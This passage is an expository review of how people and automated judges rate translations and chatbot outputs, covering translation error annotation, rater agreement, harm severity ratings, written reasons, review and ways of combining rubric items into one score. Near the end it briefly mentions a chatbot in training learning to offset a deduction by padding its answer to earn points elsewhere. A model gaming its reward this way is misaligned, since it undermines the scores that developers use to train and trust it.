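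Kocmi and colleagues found that ESA was faster than MQM. The average of the raters' median times per segment was 34 seconds for ESA and 49 for MQM. ESA raters had fewer decisions to make, but different people used each method, and some may have worked faster than others. The MQM specialists also earned twice the hourly wage, so an ESA rating cost roughly a third as much. The study has no times for Direct Assessment.

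To see how well each method ranked the translation systems, Kocmi and colleagues used WMT's MQM scores as the reference. ESA and the new MQM ratings each put 94.9% of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as the reference, and Direct Assessment did noticeably worse. The methods differed less on individual segments, where the correlations with the reference (Kendall's tau) were all low:

| Method | Correlation with WMT's MQM scores |
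|---|---|
| New MQM ratings | 0.189 |
| Direct Assessment | 0.209 |
| ESA, first group | 0.227 |
| ESA, second group | 0.250 |

Direct ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 matched WMT's MQM scores for individual segments slightly better than a repeat of the MQM annotation did. Changing the raters and software therefore affected segment scores at least as much as changing the method did.

The rankings also differed on the human translation, which WMT's MQM scores (the reference) put clearly first and Direct Assessment put in the second group. Kocmi and colleagues count this against Direct Assessment because they assume that the human translation should be the best. But 60% of the errors that WMT's MQM raters marked in it concerned fluency or style, and Direct Assessment seems more sensitive to these. The methods may therefore differ in how much weight they give to awkward wording. The right weight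 depends on the text, since awkwardness matters more in a novel than in the instructions for a fire extinguisher.

### Whether to trust the rater's score or the marks

A team using ESA can take the rater's final number as the score or calculate one by applying the MQM formula to the marked errors. The rater's number tracked the reference better in both groups (0.227 against 0.170, and 0.250 against 0.236), though the second gap is small.

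One reason for the difference may be that raters notice faults without marking them. To check that raters were paying attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". ESA raters marked the random words 56% of the time, but they gave the damaged version a lower score than the original in 86% of cases. MQM raters marked them 76% of the time, and the formula gave the damaged version a lower score in 78% of cases.

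Because ESA raters give both marks and a score, their ratings also provide a check on the formula's weights. Kocmi and colleagues tried different penalties for a major error and found that the computed scores correlated best with the raters' own when a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one, which is very close to the formula's ratio of five to one. However, the raters may have learned the ratio from the tutorial they had to complete correctly before starting, which told them to take off 20 points for a minor error and 80 for a major one, a ratio of four to one.

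The raters' scores support the objection about length less clearly. The scores correlated at −0.52 with the number of major errors in a segment, but only at −0.37 with the number of major errors relative to the segment's length. So raters, like the formula, seem to have penalised the number of major errors more than their density.

### Fewer errors, less agreement

WMT used ESA in its 2024 campaign, with professional translators as raters (*LLMs as Span Annotators*, 2025), and again in 2025. Kocmi and colleagues had tested ESA only on translation from English to German, but argued that the results would probably be similar for other languages.

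*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) showed how uncertain the MQM reference was. It reanalysed MQM ratings from the 2023 competition for English to German and Chinese to English, where three raters had independently judged each segment. Agreement on the scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was well below 0.667, the usual threshold for drawing even tentative conclusions.

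They also used the F1 score to measure how well the marked errors matched. The score is 1 if two raters mark all the same errors, and it falls if either marks errors that the other doesn't.

| What counts as a match | F1 between two raters |
|---|---|
| Overlapping errors of any kind | 0.51 |
| Overlapping errors that both call major | 0.45 |
| Overlapping errors that both call minor | 0.33 |
| Segments that both leave unmarked | 0.10 |

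Raters agreed less about minor errors than about major ones, and they almost never agreed that a segment had no errors. Almaghout and colleagues attribute this to the length of the segments. A nearly perfect translation of several paragraphs usually has some small imperfection that one rater marks and another does not. They point out that this matters more as systems improve, because the best systems increasingly differ only in their minor errors.

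An older study found a similar pattern with much weaker systems. In *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018) had two people mark and classify errors, without grading severity, in three systems' Croatian translations of 100 English sentences. Agreement (kappa) on whether a sentence contained any error was 0.80 for the worst system, 0.67 for the middle one and 0.51 for the best. Klubička and colleagues suspect that the best system's remaining errors were more debatable, but warn against reading much into the comparison. The two raters also discussed some of the difficult sentences, which probably raised all three figures.

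Training may improve agreement, but it hasn't made it high. In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024) asked six experts to choose between a GPT-4 translation and a professional's for each of 40 passages. On average, two experts made the same choice about 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Yan and colleagues then switched to MQM, with 13 types of error and two levels of severity. For each of eight tasks, they gave two experts two rounds of practice with feedback, and later had two others review the marks.

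Kappa for segments averaged 0.321 across the tasks and ranged from 0.234 to 0.544. Yan and colleagues calculated lower values, 0.208 and 0.230, for MQM ratings from WMT's 2020 and 2021 competitions. They credit their two-round process for the higher agreement, and *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) also reports an increase after a second pass over the marked errors. But the languages and texts differed, so the practice and review may not explain the whole gap.

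Some scoring rules now allow for disagreement about severity. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 2025 WMT rules for comparing two sets of marks give full credit when marks overlap and have the same severity, and partial credit when they overlap but differ in severity. A wrong severity therefore counts as a smaller failure than a missed error. Partial credit makes sense for finding errors, but it can hide disagreement that affects the label, because the severity determines whether the formula deducts one point or five.

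### Correct but unimportant

In Kim and colleagues' study of peer reviews, scientists agreed much more often on whether a criticism was correct (85.8%) than on how significant it was (59.9%). Kappa was low for both questions, though for different reasons, so the gap in raw agreement doesn't by itself show that significance was much harder to judge.

For correctness, the low kappa is partly due to lopsided labels. The published figures imply that both scientists accepted 743 of the 908 criticisms, both rejected 36, and they split on the other 129. Since they accepted about 89% of the criticisms, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. But the low kappa also reflects real disagreement about which criticisms were wrong, which is what an author most needs to know before acting on a review. Of the 165 criticisms that at least one scientist rejected, both rejected only 36.

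The labels for significance were spread more evenly. Chance alone would have produced only about 42% agreement, and the scientists achieved less than a third of the possible improvement over that. AC1 was 0.44, about half its value for correctness. Kim and colleagues therefore attribute the low kappas on their two yes-or-no questions to lopsided labels, but not the low kappa for significance.

The levels left a lot to the scientists' judgement. A criticism was significant if it was "insightful and helpful for improving the paper". It was marginally significant if it wouldn't directly improve the paper but was still worth keeping in the review, such as a note about a typo. It was not significant if it was better removed. Scientists could reasonably disagree about whether another experiment would improve a paper or just delay it, and they had no training session to agree on a common standard.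 Agreement was almost the same for criticisms written by people (60.2%) and by AI systems (59.3%), so neither kind was noticeably easier to grade.

The percentages for the two questions also aren't directly comparable. Raters are less likely to agree when choosing among three levels than between two, and percent agreement counts one rater's "significant" and another's "marginally significant" as a complete mismatch. The results support the view that people often disagree about importance, but they don't show that people agree well about correctness.

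### Grading harm

The severity of a translation error doesn't depend on who reads the translation, but safety raters often have to consider who could be harmed, and some kinds of harm are hard to recognise without having experienced them. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) worked with disabled people to define 12 categories of harm that a chatbot could cause them. These include stereotyping, pity, erasure (ignoring a disability when it is relevant), and dangerous physical advice, such as telling a blind user to touch a hot pan when they ask how to cook an egg.

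Kim, Tanase and Mallon had four people with experience of disability rate 175 prompts on several scales. The raters scored harmfulness directly from 1 to 5. They also rated how urgently someone would need to respond, the legal consequences and the harm to the person, each as mild, moderate or severe. The researchers deliberately kept these ratings separate because dangerous cooking advice may have no legal consequences, while an argument against letting blind people vote may put nobody in immediate physical danger.

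Krippendorff's alpha was 0.632 for the direct rating and between 0.43 and 0.56 for the three separate ones, so breaking severity into parts didn't make the raters more consistent. The comparison is loose, because the direct rating had five levels instead of three, and judging legal consequences needs knowledge that judging harm may not. But it is one of the few cases in which the same people gave both kinds of rating to the same material.

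The raters differed a lot in strictness, with median harmfulness ratings from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (correlation 0.99). Kim, Tanase and Mallon also report that each rater gave the highest ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability. This is hard to reconcile with the near-identical rankings, though it is plausible that people see a harm as more serious if they have faced it themselves.

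In a separate task, raters labelled 525 responses from three chatbots as harmful or safe, with two raters for each response. Both raters called 67 responses harmful and 315 safe, and they disagreed on the other 143. Kappa averaged 0.31 but was only 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. If the project had kept only the responses on which both raters agreed, 17.5% would have been harmful, compared with 23.6% of all responses after a fifth person settled the disagreements.

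A yes-or-no label can make small disagreements about severity look large. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports harm ratings on a scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". Raters disagreed most often between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful, and rarely chose opposite ends of the scale. The line between safe and harmful usually falls between those two lowest levels. If Ruth thinks a response is harmless and Daniel thinks it is mildly harmful, they are only one point apart on the scale but would give opposite yes-or-no labels.

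Some studies of harm ratings report much higher agreement. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated chatbots' responses for harmfulness on a five-point scale, with an alpha of 0.799. Some of the responses were standard refusals, which probably raised agreement because they are easy to recognise as harmless. In *Code Red!* (2025), three of the researchers sorted 1,000 responses to programming requests into ordered levels of harmfulness and reached an alpha of 0.95. They had discussed the labels beforehand, added explanations and chosen examples.

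The levels in *Code Red!* also seem to have depended largely on what the response did. One level was for responses that gave a warning and another for those that simply answered, and raters mixed these up mainly when they overlooked a short warning in a long response. Rereading the response could settle such a disagreement, but not Ruth and Daniel's, which is about what might happen after the user reads the answer. Defining severity through visible features of a response can often raise agreement, but a response with a warning isn't always less harmful than one without.

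### Spelling out the consequences

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, took the opposite approach and had language models spell out the possible consequences of answering a request. For each request, a model lists everyone the answer could affect, the actions that could harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. It then labels every effect on three scales:

- Likelihood is low, medium or high.
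- Extent is minor, significant, substantial or major.
- Immediacy is either immediate or downstream, meaning later and less direct.

This covers three of the four questions in a full impact assessment. It has no separate label for whether the harm is reversible, although immediacy may suggest how much time there is to prevent it.

The analysis is far too long for a human rater to do. The models listed more than 10 affected people or groups per request on average, with at least three actions for each and three effects for each action. That comes to at least 90 effects and 270 labels for an average request. A project with human raters would have to limit them to the few effects that seem most important, and the raters might choose different ones.

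Li and colleagues add up the effects to get a harmfulness score. The contribution of each harmful effect is

weight of the action × weight of the likelihood × weight of the extent × weight of the immediacy

The weights for harmful effects lie between 0 and 1, and beneficial effects lower the total, but at a reduced weight. The weights for each effect are multiplied, so a harmful effect with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 would add 0.4 to the score. A low weight on any one scale can therefore make a very serious effect add little to the score.

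Li and colleagues set the full system's 28 weights to the values that best separated 250 harmful requests from 250 harmless ones. Unlikely effects got a weight close to zero. Minor effects also got almost no weight, while the other three levels of extent all had the same weight. A benefit counted for less than 8% as much as a harm.

Li and colleagues fitted these weights to labels that recorded only whether a request was harmful, not how harmful it was. The weights therefore don't show that the difference between a significant and a major harm is unimportant. On a set of public tests, a smaller model trained to produce the same kind of analysis identified harmful requests with an average F1 score of 0.81, while existing systems scored below 0.72.

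The same weights could understate the harm in the answer about rice. Suppose a rater labels a day of sickness in a healthy adult as minor, and serious illness in a frail older person as major but unlikely. Neither effect would add much to the score, so the claim about overnight rice would be scored as almost harmless. A team that shared Daniel's concern could raise the weight for unlikely effects, and anyone who disagreed could see what it had changed.

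## Requiring written reasons and having them reviewed

A rating of "moderate" harm records the rater's conclusion but not the reasons for it. A project can require raters to write down their reasons too. This could improve labels in several ways, which differ in who has to read the reasons.

| Possible benefit | Who has to read the reason | What might happen with the rice answer |
|---|---|---|
| The rater looks again | Nobody | Ruth searches for guidance to cite, learns that the toxin survives reheating, and lowers her score |
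| Careless work becomes visible | Project staff, or software | A rater gives "good answer" as the reason for every score |
| Someone corrects the label | A reviewer | Daniel sees that Ruth relied on a recipe site and changes her 4 to a 2 |
| The reason becomes training data | Developers, who train a model on it | A model learns which sentence cost the answer its points |

The main experiments date from 2016. Crowdworkers judged web pages and sentences about people rather than AI outputs, so the results are evidence about how people rate things.

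### Copying out the evidence

In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate how relevant 700 web pages were to a search. In one version, workers only chose a rating on a four-point scale. In the other, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support the rating. Five workers judged each page in each version, and the researchers compared the ratings with labels from TREC, a long-running programme for evaluating search engines.

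| Measure | Rating only | Rating with excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker (relevant or not) | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of one worker (three levels of relevance) | 47% | 64% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined (relevant or not) | 86% | 92% |
| Average time for experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

Nobody read the excerpts to produce these figures, so the gain must come from the requirement to copy them. The requirement may have made workers look at the pages more carefully, or it may have put off careless workers. Both versions paid five cents, so someone who wanted to click at random had good reason to avoid the version that required copying.

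In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) checked whether the excerpt version had attracted more experienced workers. In the 43% of the data that had not been lost, workers who had completed at least 20 tasks did about three-quarters of the work in both versions. These experienced workers were 63% accurate without excerpts and 78.5% accurate with them, while less experienced workers were 61.5% and 74.7% accurate. Experience therefore doesn't explain the gain, although a difference in diligence still could.

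Copying excerpts added little time once workers were used to the task. But newer workers took longer to get up to speed when they had to copy text, and experienced workers made only about half of the judgements. Kutlu and colleagues also cite a 2007 study of film reviews in which marking the supporting phrases doubled the time per review. The extra accuracy can make up for some extra time, though. Three judgements with excerpts reached nearly 90% accuracy for 15 cents, while five without them reached 86% for 25 cents.

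The figures for agreement between workers are harder to trust. McDonnell and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 without excerpts and 0.79 with them. A kappa of 0.61 means two workers agreed on roughly 80% of the pages. Workers who are each right 65% of the time can agree that often only if they make many of the same mistakes. If they did, combining five workers' answers should not have raised accuracy to 86%.

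An excerpt is also limited as a reason because it shows which passage the rater had in mind but not why it matters. No excerpt can prove that a page is irrelevant, since the useful part may be somewhere else. Some workers typed "N/A" for irrelevant pages, and others wanted a box for comments in their own words.

The advantage of excerpts is that software can confirm they come from the page and compare those chosen by different workers. McDonnell and colleagues discarded judgements whose excerpts overlapped little with anyone else's, which raised the accuracy of five workers' combined judgements from 92% to 96%. But the method has not proved reliable. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgements with excerpts for a larger follow-up, *Crowd vs. Expert*, and Kutlu and colleagues (2020) report that the same kind of filtering made those labels less accurate.

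### Defending an answer and reconsidering it

Free-written reasons can include things that an excerpt can't, such as how a rule applies. In *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016), workers decided whether a sentence showed that a named person had lived in a named place. The rules were not obvious, since holding national office in a country counted as living there but working in a city did not.

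One group of 51 workers only answered the questions, and their accuracy was 59%. Another group of 116 answered each question, explained their answer in a text box, then read an argument for the opposite answer and could change their mind. Their accuracy was 66% initially and 71% after reconsidering.

Workers gave those initial answers before writing their reasons, so writing a reason can't have improved the answer it explained. They may have thought harder because they knew they would have to explain their answers, or learned from reading arguments about earlier sentences. They could also earn bonuses for good arguments and for correct final answers. Drapeau and colleagues add that they can't rule out a difference in who took part.

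The choice of sentences is a more serious problem. The researchers used 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially difficult, and the correct answer to every one was yes. Accuracy was therefore the share of workers who said yes, and anything that made them more likely to say yes would have raised it. A fair test would include sentences whose correct answer was no.

Kutlu and colleagues cite a study of image labelling by Chang and colleagues (2017), in which asking for free-text justifications did not improve accuracy unless the researchers then used the justifications in some way.

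Explaining and reconsidering took Drapeau and colleagues' workers a median of 25 minutes for 20 sentences, compared with 15 minutes for answers alone. The researchers also simulated spending the same budget on each method. Their full procedure reached 84% accuracy, while collecting more plain answers never got above 65%. Kutlu and colleagues describe this result as showing that more plain answers were the better use of a fixed budget, but the original figures don't support that.

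Most of the advantage depended on using written reasons to select workers. Drapeau and colleagues chose people whose reasons on practice questions scored as complex on a standard readability formula. These workers were right 63% of the time before reading a counterargument, slightly less often than the whole group of 116, and 78% of the time afterwards. Without this selection, the procedure did only about as well as plain answers on a budget of 30 cents per question. Selecting workers this way could also exclude careful people who write simply, including many working in a second language.

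### Reasons before or after the verdict

Labelling projects differ in when they ask for reasons. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) draws on three sets of human labels, each collected in a different order. In one, people decided whether a film review was positive or negative and then marked the words that supported their choice. In another, people were told the correct verdict and asked to find support for it. In the third, which covered claims about climate change, people marked the relevant parts of several pieces of evidence before anyone gave the claim an overall label.

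A rater who has to find the evidence first may discover that it supports a different verdict. If Ruth instead gives the rice answer a 4 and then has to explain why, she can truthfully write that it is clear, practical and mostly correct without looking up the claim about overnight rice.

But reasons written afterwards can still affect the verdict if the rater knows in advance that they will be required. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people judged more consistently when they had to justify how they reached their judgements. This fits Drapeau and colleagues' result for initial answers. It also suggests telling raters at the start that they will have to give reasons.

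Giving reasons first can make some judgements worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked students to taste and rate several strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with trained tasters than students who just tasted and rated did. Wilson and Schooler argue that people who look for reasons settle on ones that are easy to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter most.

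The same could happen with a chatbot's message of condolence. A rater may sense that it is cold but find it easier to write that it is polite, complete and free of errors, and then score it to match those reasons. This risk is smaller for factual claims, because looking for reasons leads the rater to evidence they can check. It therefore seems sensible to ask for evidence before a verdict on accuracy, and for a first impression before any analysis of tone or humour. This is an inference, since neither psychological study had people rate AI outputs. A project could test it by recording a quick score, the reasons and a final score, and checking whether the changes improved the scores.

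### The same label for different reasons

Written reasons can show that two raters chose the same label for different reasons. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, studied a task in which people read two sentences and say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers sorted the explanations people had written for their choices into eight kinds, such as pointing out a logical conflict, drawing on general knowledge or noting that the first sentence doesn't mention something.

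For each item, Hong and colleagues measured how much four people overlapped in the kinds of explanation they gave, with 1 meaning that all four gave the same kinds.

| How the four people labelled the item | Overlap in VariErr dataset | Overlap in LiveNLI dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All four gave the same label | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Three against one | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Two against two | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Three different labels | 0.50 | 0.54 |

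In VariErr, raters who agreed on the label tended to give more similar reasons. In LiveNLI, raters' reasons overlapped by almost the same amount when they split two against two on the label as when they all agreed. Some raters also strongly favoured certain kinds of reasons. One LiveNLI rater based 54% of their explanations on inferences from general knowledge, while another did so for 16%.

People also gave the same reason for different labels. In one case, two people pointed out that the first sentence didn't mention something, but one called the pair neutral and the other called it a contradiction. They disagreed about which label the omission called for, so a clearer definition of "contradiction" might have settled the matter.

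The categories were fairly reliable. When a second person classified 100 explanations from each dataset, Cohen's kappa was 0.79 for VariErr and 0.83 for LiveNLI. People may agree less about which exact words count as evidence. Brandl and Eberle had three people mark the parts of Wikipedia passages that supported or contradicted claims about climate change. The average kappa among the three was 0.36, although matching word for word is a strict test.

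Raters' reasons can matter even when their labels match. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both give the rice answer a 2, Ruth because of the false claim about reheating and Daniel because the answer never says how soon to refrigerate the rice. If the developer fixes only the false claim, only Ruth will raise her score, which the developer couldn't have predicted from the original scores alone.

### Reasons in current AI labelling

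NVIDIA's raters wrote reasons for their preferences in both HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Such reasons can help later users of the data understand a puzzling label. In a pilot study by McDonnell and colleagues, the workers and one of the researchers agreed with one another but not with the official labels for the pages. The official labels came without reasons, so nobody could work out why they differed, and the team had to switch to a different set.

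A project can require reasons without using them to decide which labels to keep. The filtering that raised NVIDIA's agreement figures kept the three most similar preferences for each pair of responses, regardless of the reasons given. Suppose three raters slightly prefer a fluent response, while two strongly prefer the other because they have found a dangerous error in the fluent one. The filter would drop the two, even though they had the better reason. A reviewer could catch this by reading the justifications, but would have to read several for every pair.

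Reasons can also serve as training data. Drapeau and colleagues cite studies in which classifiers improved when people had highlighted the parts of a text or image that supported their labels. Developers can also train models to write their own reasons.

The reasons discussed so far concern the output, but a rater's background may also explain a judgement, as it did for the disabled raters who assessed harms to disabled people. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of short texts and then reflect on their judgements. Workers first described their social identities. For each text, they said which parts of their identity or background had felt relevant, highlighted the words that had shaped their reading, and wrote a short explanation linking the two. The researchers call this reflexive annotating.

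Many datasets record raters' age, gender or nationality, but not which of these affected a particular judgement. A rater who is a nurse and a migrant might draw on nursing for a text about hospitals and on migration for one about housing. Arzberger and colleagues found that people mentioned different parts of their identity for different texts. People also slowed down, imagined how others might see the situation, and sometimes changed their minds or admitted that they were poorly placed to judge.

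The study was qualitative and had no comparison group that gave only ratings, so it doesn't show that the labels became more accurate or consistent. The method is slow. Workers took an average of 32 minutes for the introduction and two rounds of labelling, or about £4.80 per worker at the study's hourly rate. Some workers also felt emotionally exposed. A project could reserve the method for a small sample of contested outputs and let people decline to answer.

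### Having a second person review the label

A reviewer starts from someone else's judgement and can keep or change it. McDonnell and colleagues tested this by showing workers a web page with an earlier worker's rating and excerpt, attributed to "Tom". The reviewer said whether they agreed, gave a new rating if they didn't, and explained their decision.

The initial ratings were correct for 78% of the pages. Reviewers corrected 82% of the errors and introduced no new ones, which would bring accuracy to 96%. That is about the highest accuracy possible, since one of the researchers agreed with the official labels 95% of the time when judging 200 of the pages without seeing those labels.

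Accuracy depends heavily on how a project combines the two verdicts. McDonnell and colleagues report only 85% accuracy for one worker plus one reviewer. They apparently counted the two verdicts as equal votes, and Kutlu and colleagues explain that a tie went to "not relevant". This would have discarded many of the reviewers' corrections. If reviewers are as reliable as these were, their verdict should replace the original one.

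The excerpts made some corrections easy. One worker had rated a page "definitely not relevant" to a search about adopting a dog, but had copied out a passage about dogs in need of a home. The reviewer decided the page was relevant. Another reviewer lowered the rating of a page about dog rescue because it was Australian and they guessed that the person searching was in the United States, although the request didn't mention a country. The reviewer had to explain the change, so others could see the guess and disagree with it. But every reviewer saw an excerpt, so the experiment doesn't show how much the excerpts helped beyond having a second person check the rating.

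*MQM Re-Annotation* tested a second pass without written reasons. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations of news articles, using the MQM method for scoring translations. Later, they reviewed existing marks and could delete, change or add to them. Some reviewed their own earlier marks and others another person's, without being told whose they were.

| Second pass | Own marks, Chinese to English | Another person's, Chinese to English | Own marks, English to German | Another person's, English to German |
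|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 10.9% | 25.3% | 10.2% | 20.9% |
| Changed | 7.8% | 12.8% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Kept | 81.3% | 61.9% | 83.4% | 67.3% |
| Added, as a share of existing marks | 30.1% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 54.6% |

Raters who reviewed their own work kept most of their marks but added 30% to 41% more. The review seems to have helped mainly by letting them find errors they had missed, and a second look was enough for that. Some of the gain from requiring reasons may also come from raters looking again.

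To see whether the second pass made the marks more consistent, the researchers compared pairs of raters who had not seen each other's work. In each pair, one rater had reviewed their own marks and the other had reviewed a third person's. The F1 score for overlap between the marked passages rose from 0.31–0.35 before the reviews to 0.36–0.39 after them. Marking more text makes some overlap more likely by chance, but the scores calculated from the marks also agreed more often about which of two translations was better, or that they were equal. That agreement rose from 53–58% before the reviews to 57–66% after.

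These gains are modest for roughly twice the work. A project could instead spend the extra time on a second independent set of marks, and the comparison doesn't show which would produce better labels.

### When agreement is only deference

A reviewer who accepts every existing mark will agree perfectly with the previous rater and add nothing. To test for this, the re-annotation researchers planted false marks on words where none of the three original raters had found an error. Reviewers left 12.8% of them unchanged in the Chinese-to-English translations and 24.8% in the English-to-German ones. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, because a few reviewers accepted far more than the rest, including one who kept 78.8%. Planting a few false marks is an easy way for a project to identify such reviewers.

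Arguments can be persuasive without being right. In an early version of Drapeau and colleagues' system, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong answer after reading a good one. In a later experiment, workers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading an argument by the researchers, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers. But the changes prompted by the researchers' arguments were no more likely to be towards the correct answer.

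Adjudication, the settling of disagreements between raters, can have the same problem. A project can ask another person to decide, as DisaBench did for responses that two raters had labelled differently, or have the raters discuss the item until they agree. In a discussion, the more senior, confident or stubborn person may win. If Ruth gives way because Daniel used to work in a restaurant kitchen, the record will show the same two matching labels as if he had shown her the food-safety guidance.

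Written exchanges leave a record of what changed someone's mind. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) built Cicero, a system in which crowdworkers could argue over several turns instead of reading a single counterargument. Kutlu and colleagues say that it produced accurate labels but cost too much for many tasks. Discussion can't resolve every disagreement, either. Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) point out that earlier work focused on correct answers and assumed it could. Ruth and Daniel can settle whether the toxin survives reheating, but they may never agree on how much weight to give a small risk to a frail person, and forcing a consensus would hide that disagreement.

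Projects that use discussion should keep the labels raters gave beforehand and calculate agreement from those. To test whether discussion has led to a shared standard, they can have separate groups label the same items and compare the results. When Lee and colleagues did something similar with chatbot replies, the researchers in each pair agreed well with each other, but the pairs had settled on different rules.

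Adjudicating only disputed items takes less work than reviewing everything, but it misses errors that raters share, because items with matching labels don't go to an adjudicator. A project can catch some of these errors by also reviewing a random sample of items on which raters agreed.

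## Combining the steps into one label, and what it costs

A structured protocol produces several small judgements, but training and evaluation usually need one label per output. A project can calculate that label with a formula or ask the rater to choose it after reviewing the completed steps. Identical judgements can lead to very different labels depending on how a project combines them.

### The rice answer under each rule

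Suppose Ruth has checked the answer about leftover rice and marked four claims as true and the claim about overnight rice as false. The project wants a label from 1 to 5. Each formula gives the answer a share of the available points, from 0 to 1, which the project converts to a label and rounds:

label = 1 + 4 × share

| Rule | What happens to the rice answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | It passes four claims out of five, a share of 0.8 | 4 |
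| Weighted sum | The overnight claim is worth 5 points, the shallow dish 2 and the other three claims 1 each, so the answer earns 5 points out of 10 | 3 |
| Learned weights, from users' scores | A safety claim counts two-thirds as much as a cooking tip, which gives a share of 0.85 | 4 |
| Learned weights, from food-safety experts' scores | A safety claim counts six times as much as a cooking tip, which gives a share of 0.6 | 3 |
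| Veto | The overnight claim is mandatory, so the share is 0 | 1 |
| Overall judgement after the steps | Ruth thinks the harm is moderate and Daniel thinks it is serious | Ruth 3, Daniel 2 |

To learn weights, a team takes answers that already have overall scores and finds the weights that best reproduce those scores. The weights then reflect what the scorers cared about or overlooked. In this example, users rarely noticed unsafe advice, so safety claims got a low weight. But even with the experts' weights, the rice answer doesn't fall below a 3. One of its two safety claims is right (that rice cools faster in a shallow dish), so its share stays above half however much safety counts.

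*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests quickly checking any such formula by working out how much of the score an answer keeps if it fails an essential requirement and meets all the others. The rice answer keeps 80% under the equal average, 50% under the weighted sum and nothing under the veto. The equal average makes sense only if the overnight claim matters no more than the tip about a spoonful of water.

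### Choosing the weights

Automatic judges that apply rubrics typically weight every item equally, according to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026). This avoids arguments about which items matter most, but several trivial items can then outweigh an essential one. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an incorrect answer about the capital of France with a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than a plain answer that says Paris. Overlapping items cause a similar problem, because an answer can earn credit three times for the same recommendation.

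Many projects therefore have people set the weights. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, annotators weight each pass-or-fail item by its importance to the task. A report's score is the weight of the items it passes divided by the total weight. The benchmark averages scores equally across tasks, so a task with a long rubric counts the same as one with a short one.

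Yang and colleagues doubt that language models can reliably assign numerical weights to a whole rubric at once. They have a model choose the more important item in every pair, showing each pair in both orders, and ignore any preference that changes with the order. They then calculate the weights that best fit these comparisons. A rubric with 5 items needs 20 comparisons and one with 20 items needs 380, but the weights can be reused for every answer to the same prompt. They report that these weights outperformed equal weights on six benchmarks of human or reference preferences.

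Changing the weights or the grouping of items made little difference to accuracy in *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers kept a model's item judgements fixed and combined them in four ways, using either importance ratings from 1 to 5 or weights calculated from the item scores, with items either in a flat list or grouped under broader headings. Accuracy in picking the better of two responses ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge model and from 71.3% to 73.3% with another. The comparison did not include a veto, which can change a label far more than different weights do.

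Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, compared equal weights with a benchmark's official importance weights and with learned weights. They tested each set of weights in ten settings, using two judge models and five ways of converting the judges' scores, and counted how often it put a whole group of responses in the correct order. The official weights did worse than equal weights in four settings, better in four and the same in two. Learned weights did better than equal weights in nine, by 0.4 to 5.2 percentage points, but they need labelled data and can overfit it.

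This was a poor test of the official weights, because the "correct" order depended only on how many criteria each response met, as if all were equally important. Weights that reflect importance therefore had little chance to help, and the results don't show whether they would bring the labels closer to what people value.

Fan and colleagues also found that criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence on the combined score. Their judge models scored each criterion separately, and the gap in scores between responses that met a criterion and responses that didn't was much larger for some criteria than for others. The same can happen with human raters. If Daniel gives every answer a 4 for clarity but uses the whole scale for accuracy, the average of his two scores ranks the answers by accuracy alone.

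With one judge and dataset, making the gaps equal reduced the share of groups in the correct order from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because it magnified the noise in criteria with small gaps. Limiting how far any one criterion could move the total raised the share to 77.2%.

### Letting one fault decide

Averages and weighted sums let an answer's strengths make up for its faults. This is reasonable if the fault is a clumsy sentence, but not if a contract review misses the liability clause. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses that example to justify a veto. A response scores 0 if it fails any mandatory criterion. Otherwise, its score is

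0.40 + 0.35 × g + 0.25 × i

where g is the share of "good-to-have" criteria it meets and i is the share of "ideal" ones. A response that meets only the mandatory criteria gets 0.40, and one that meets everything gets 1.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a similar rule. A response gets 0 if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, but it can partly meet one and still keep its score.

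Vetoes are particularly useful in training, where a chatbot may learn to offset a deduction by adding material that earns points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups its criteria and gives each group a "failure clause". Under one such clause, a response that delays urgent medical care gets no credit for that group, whatever else it contains. The response can still earn credit in other groups, which can partly offset the loss.

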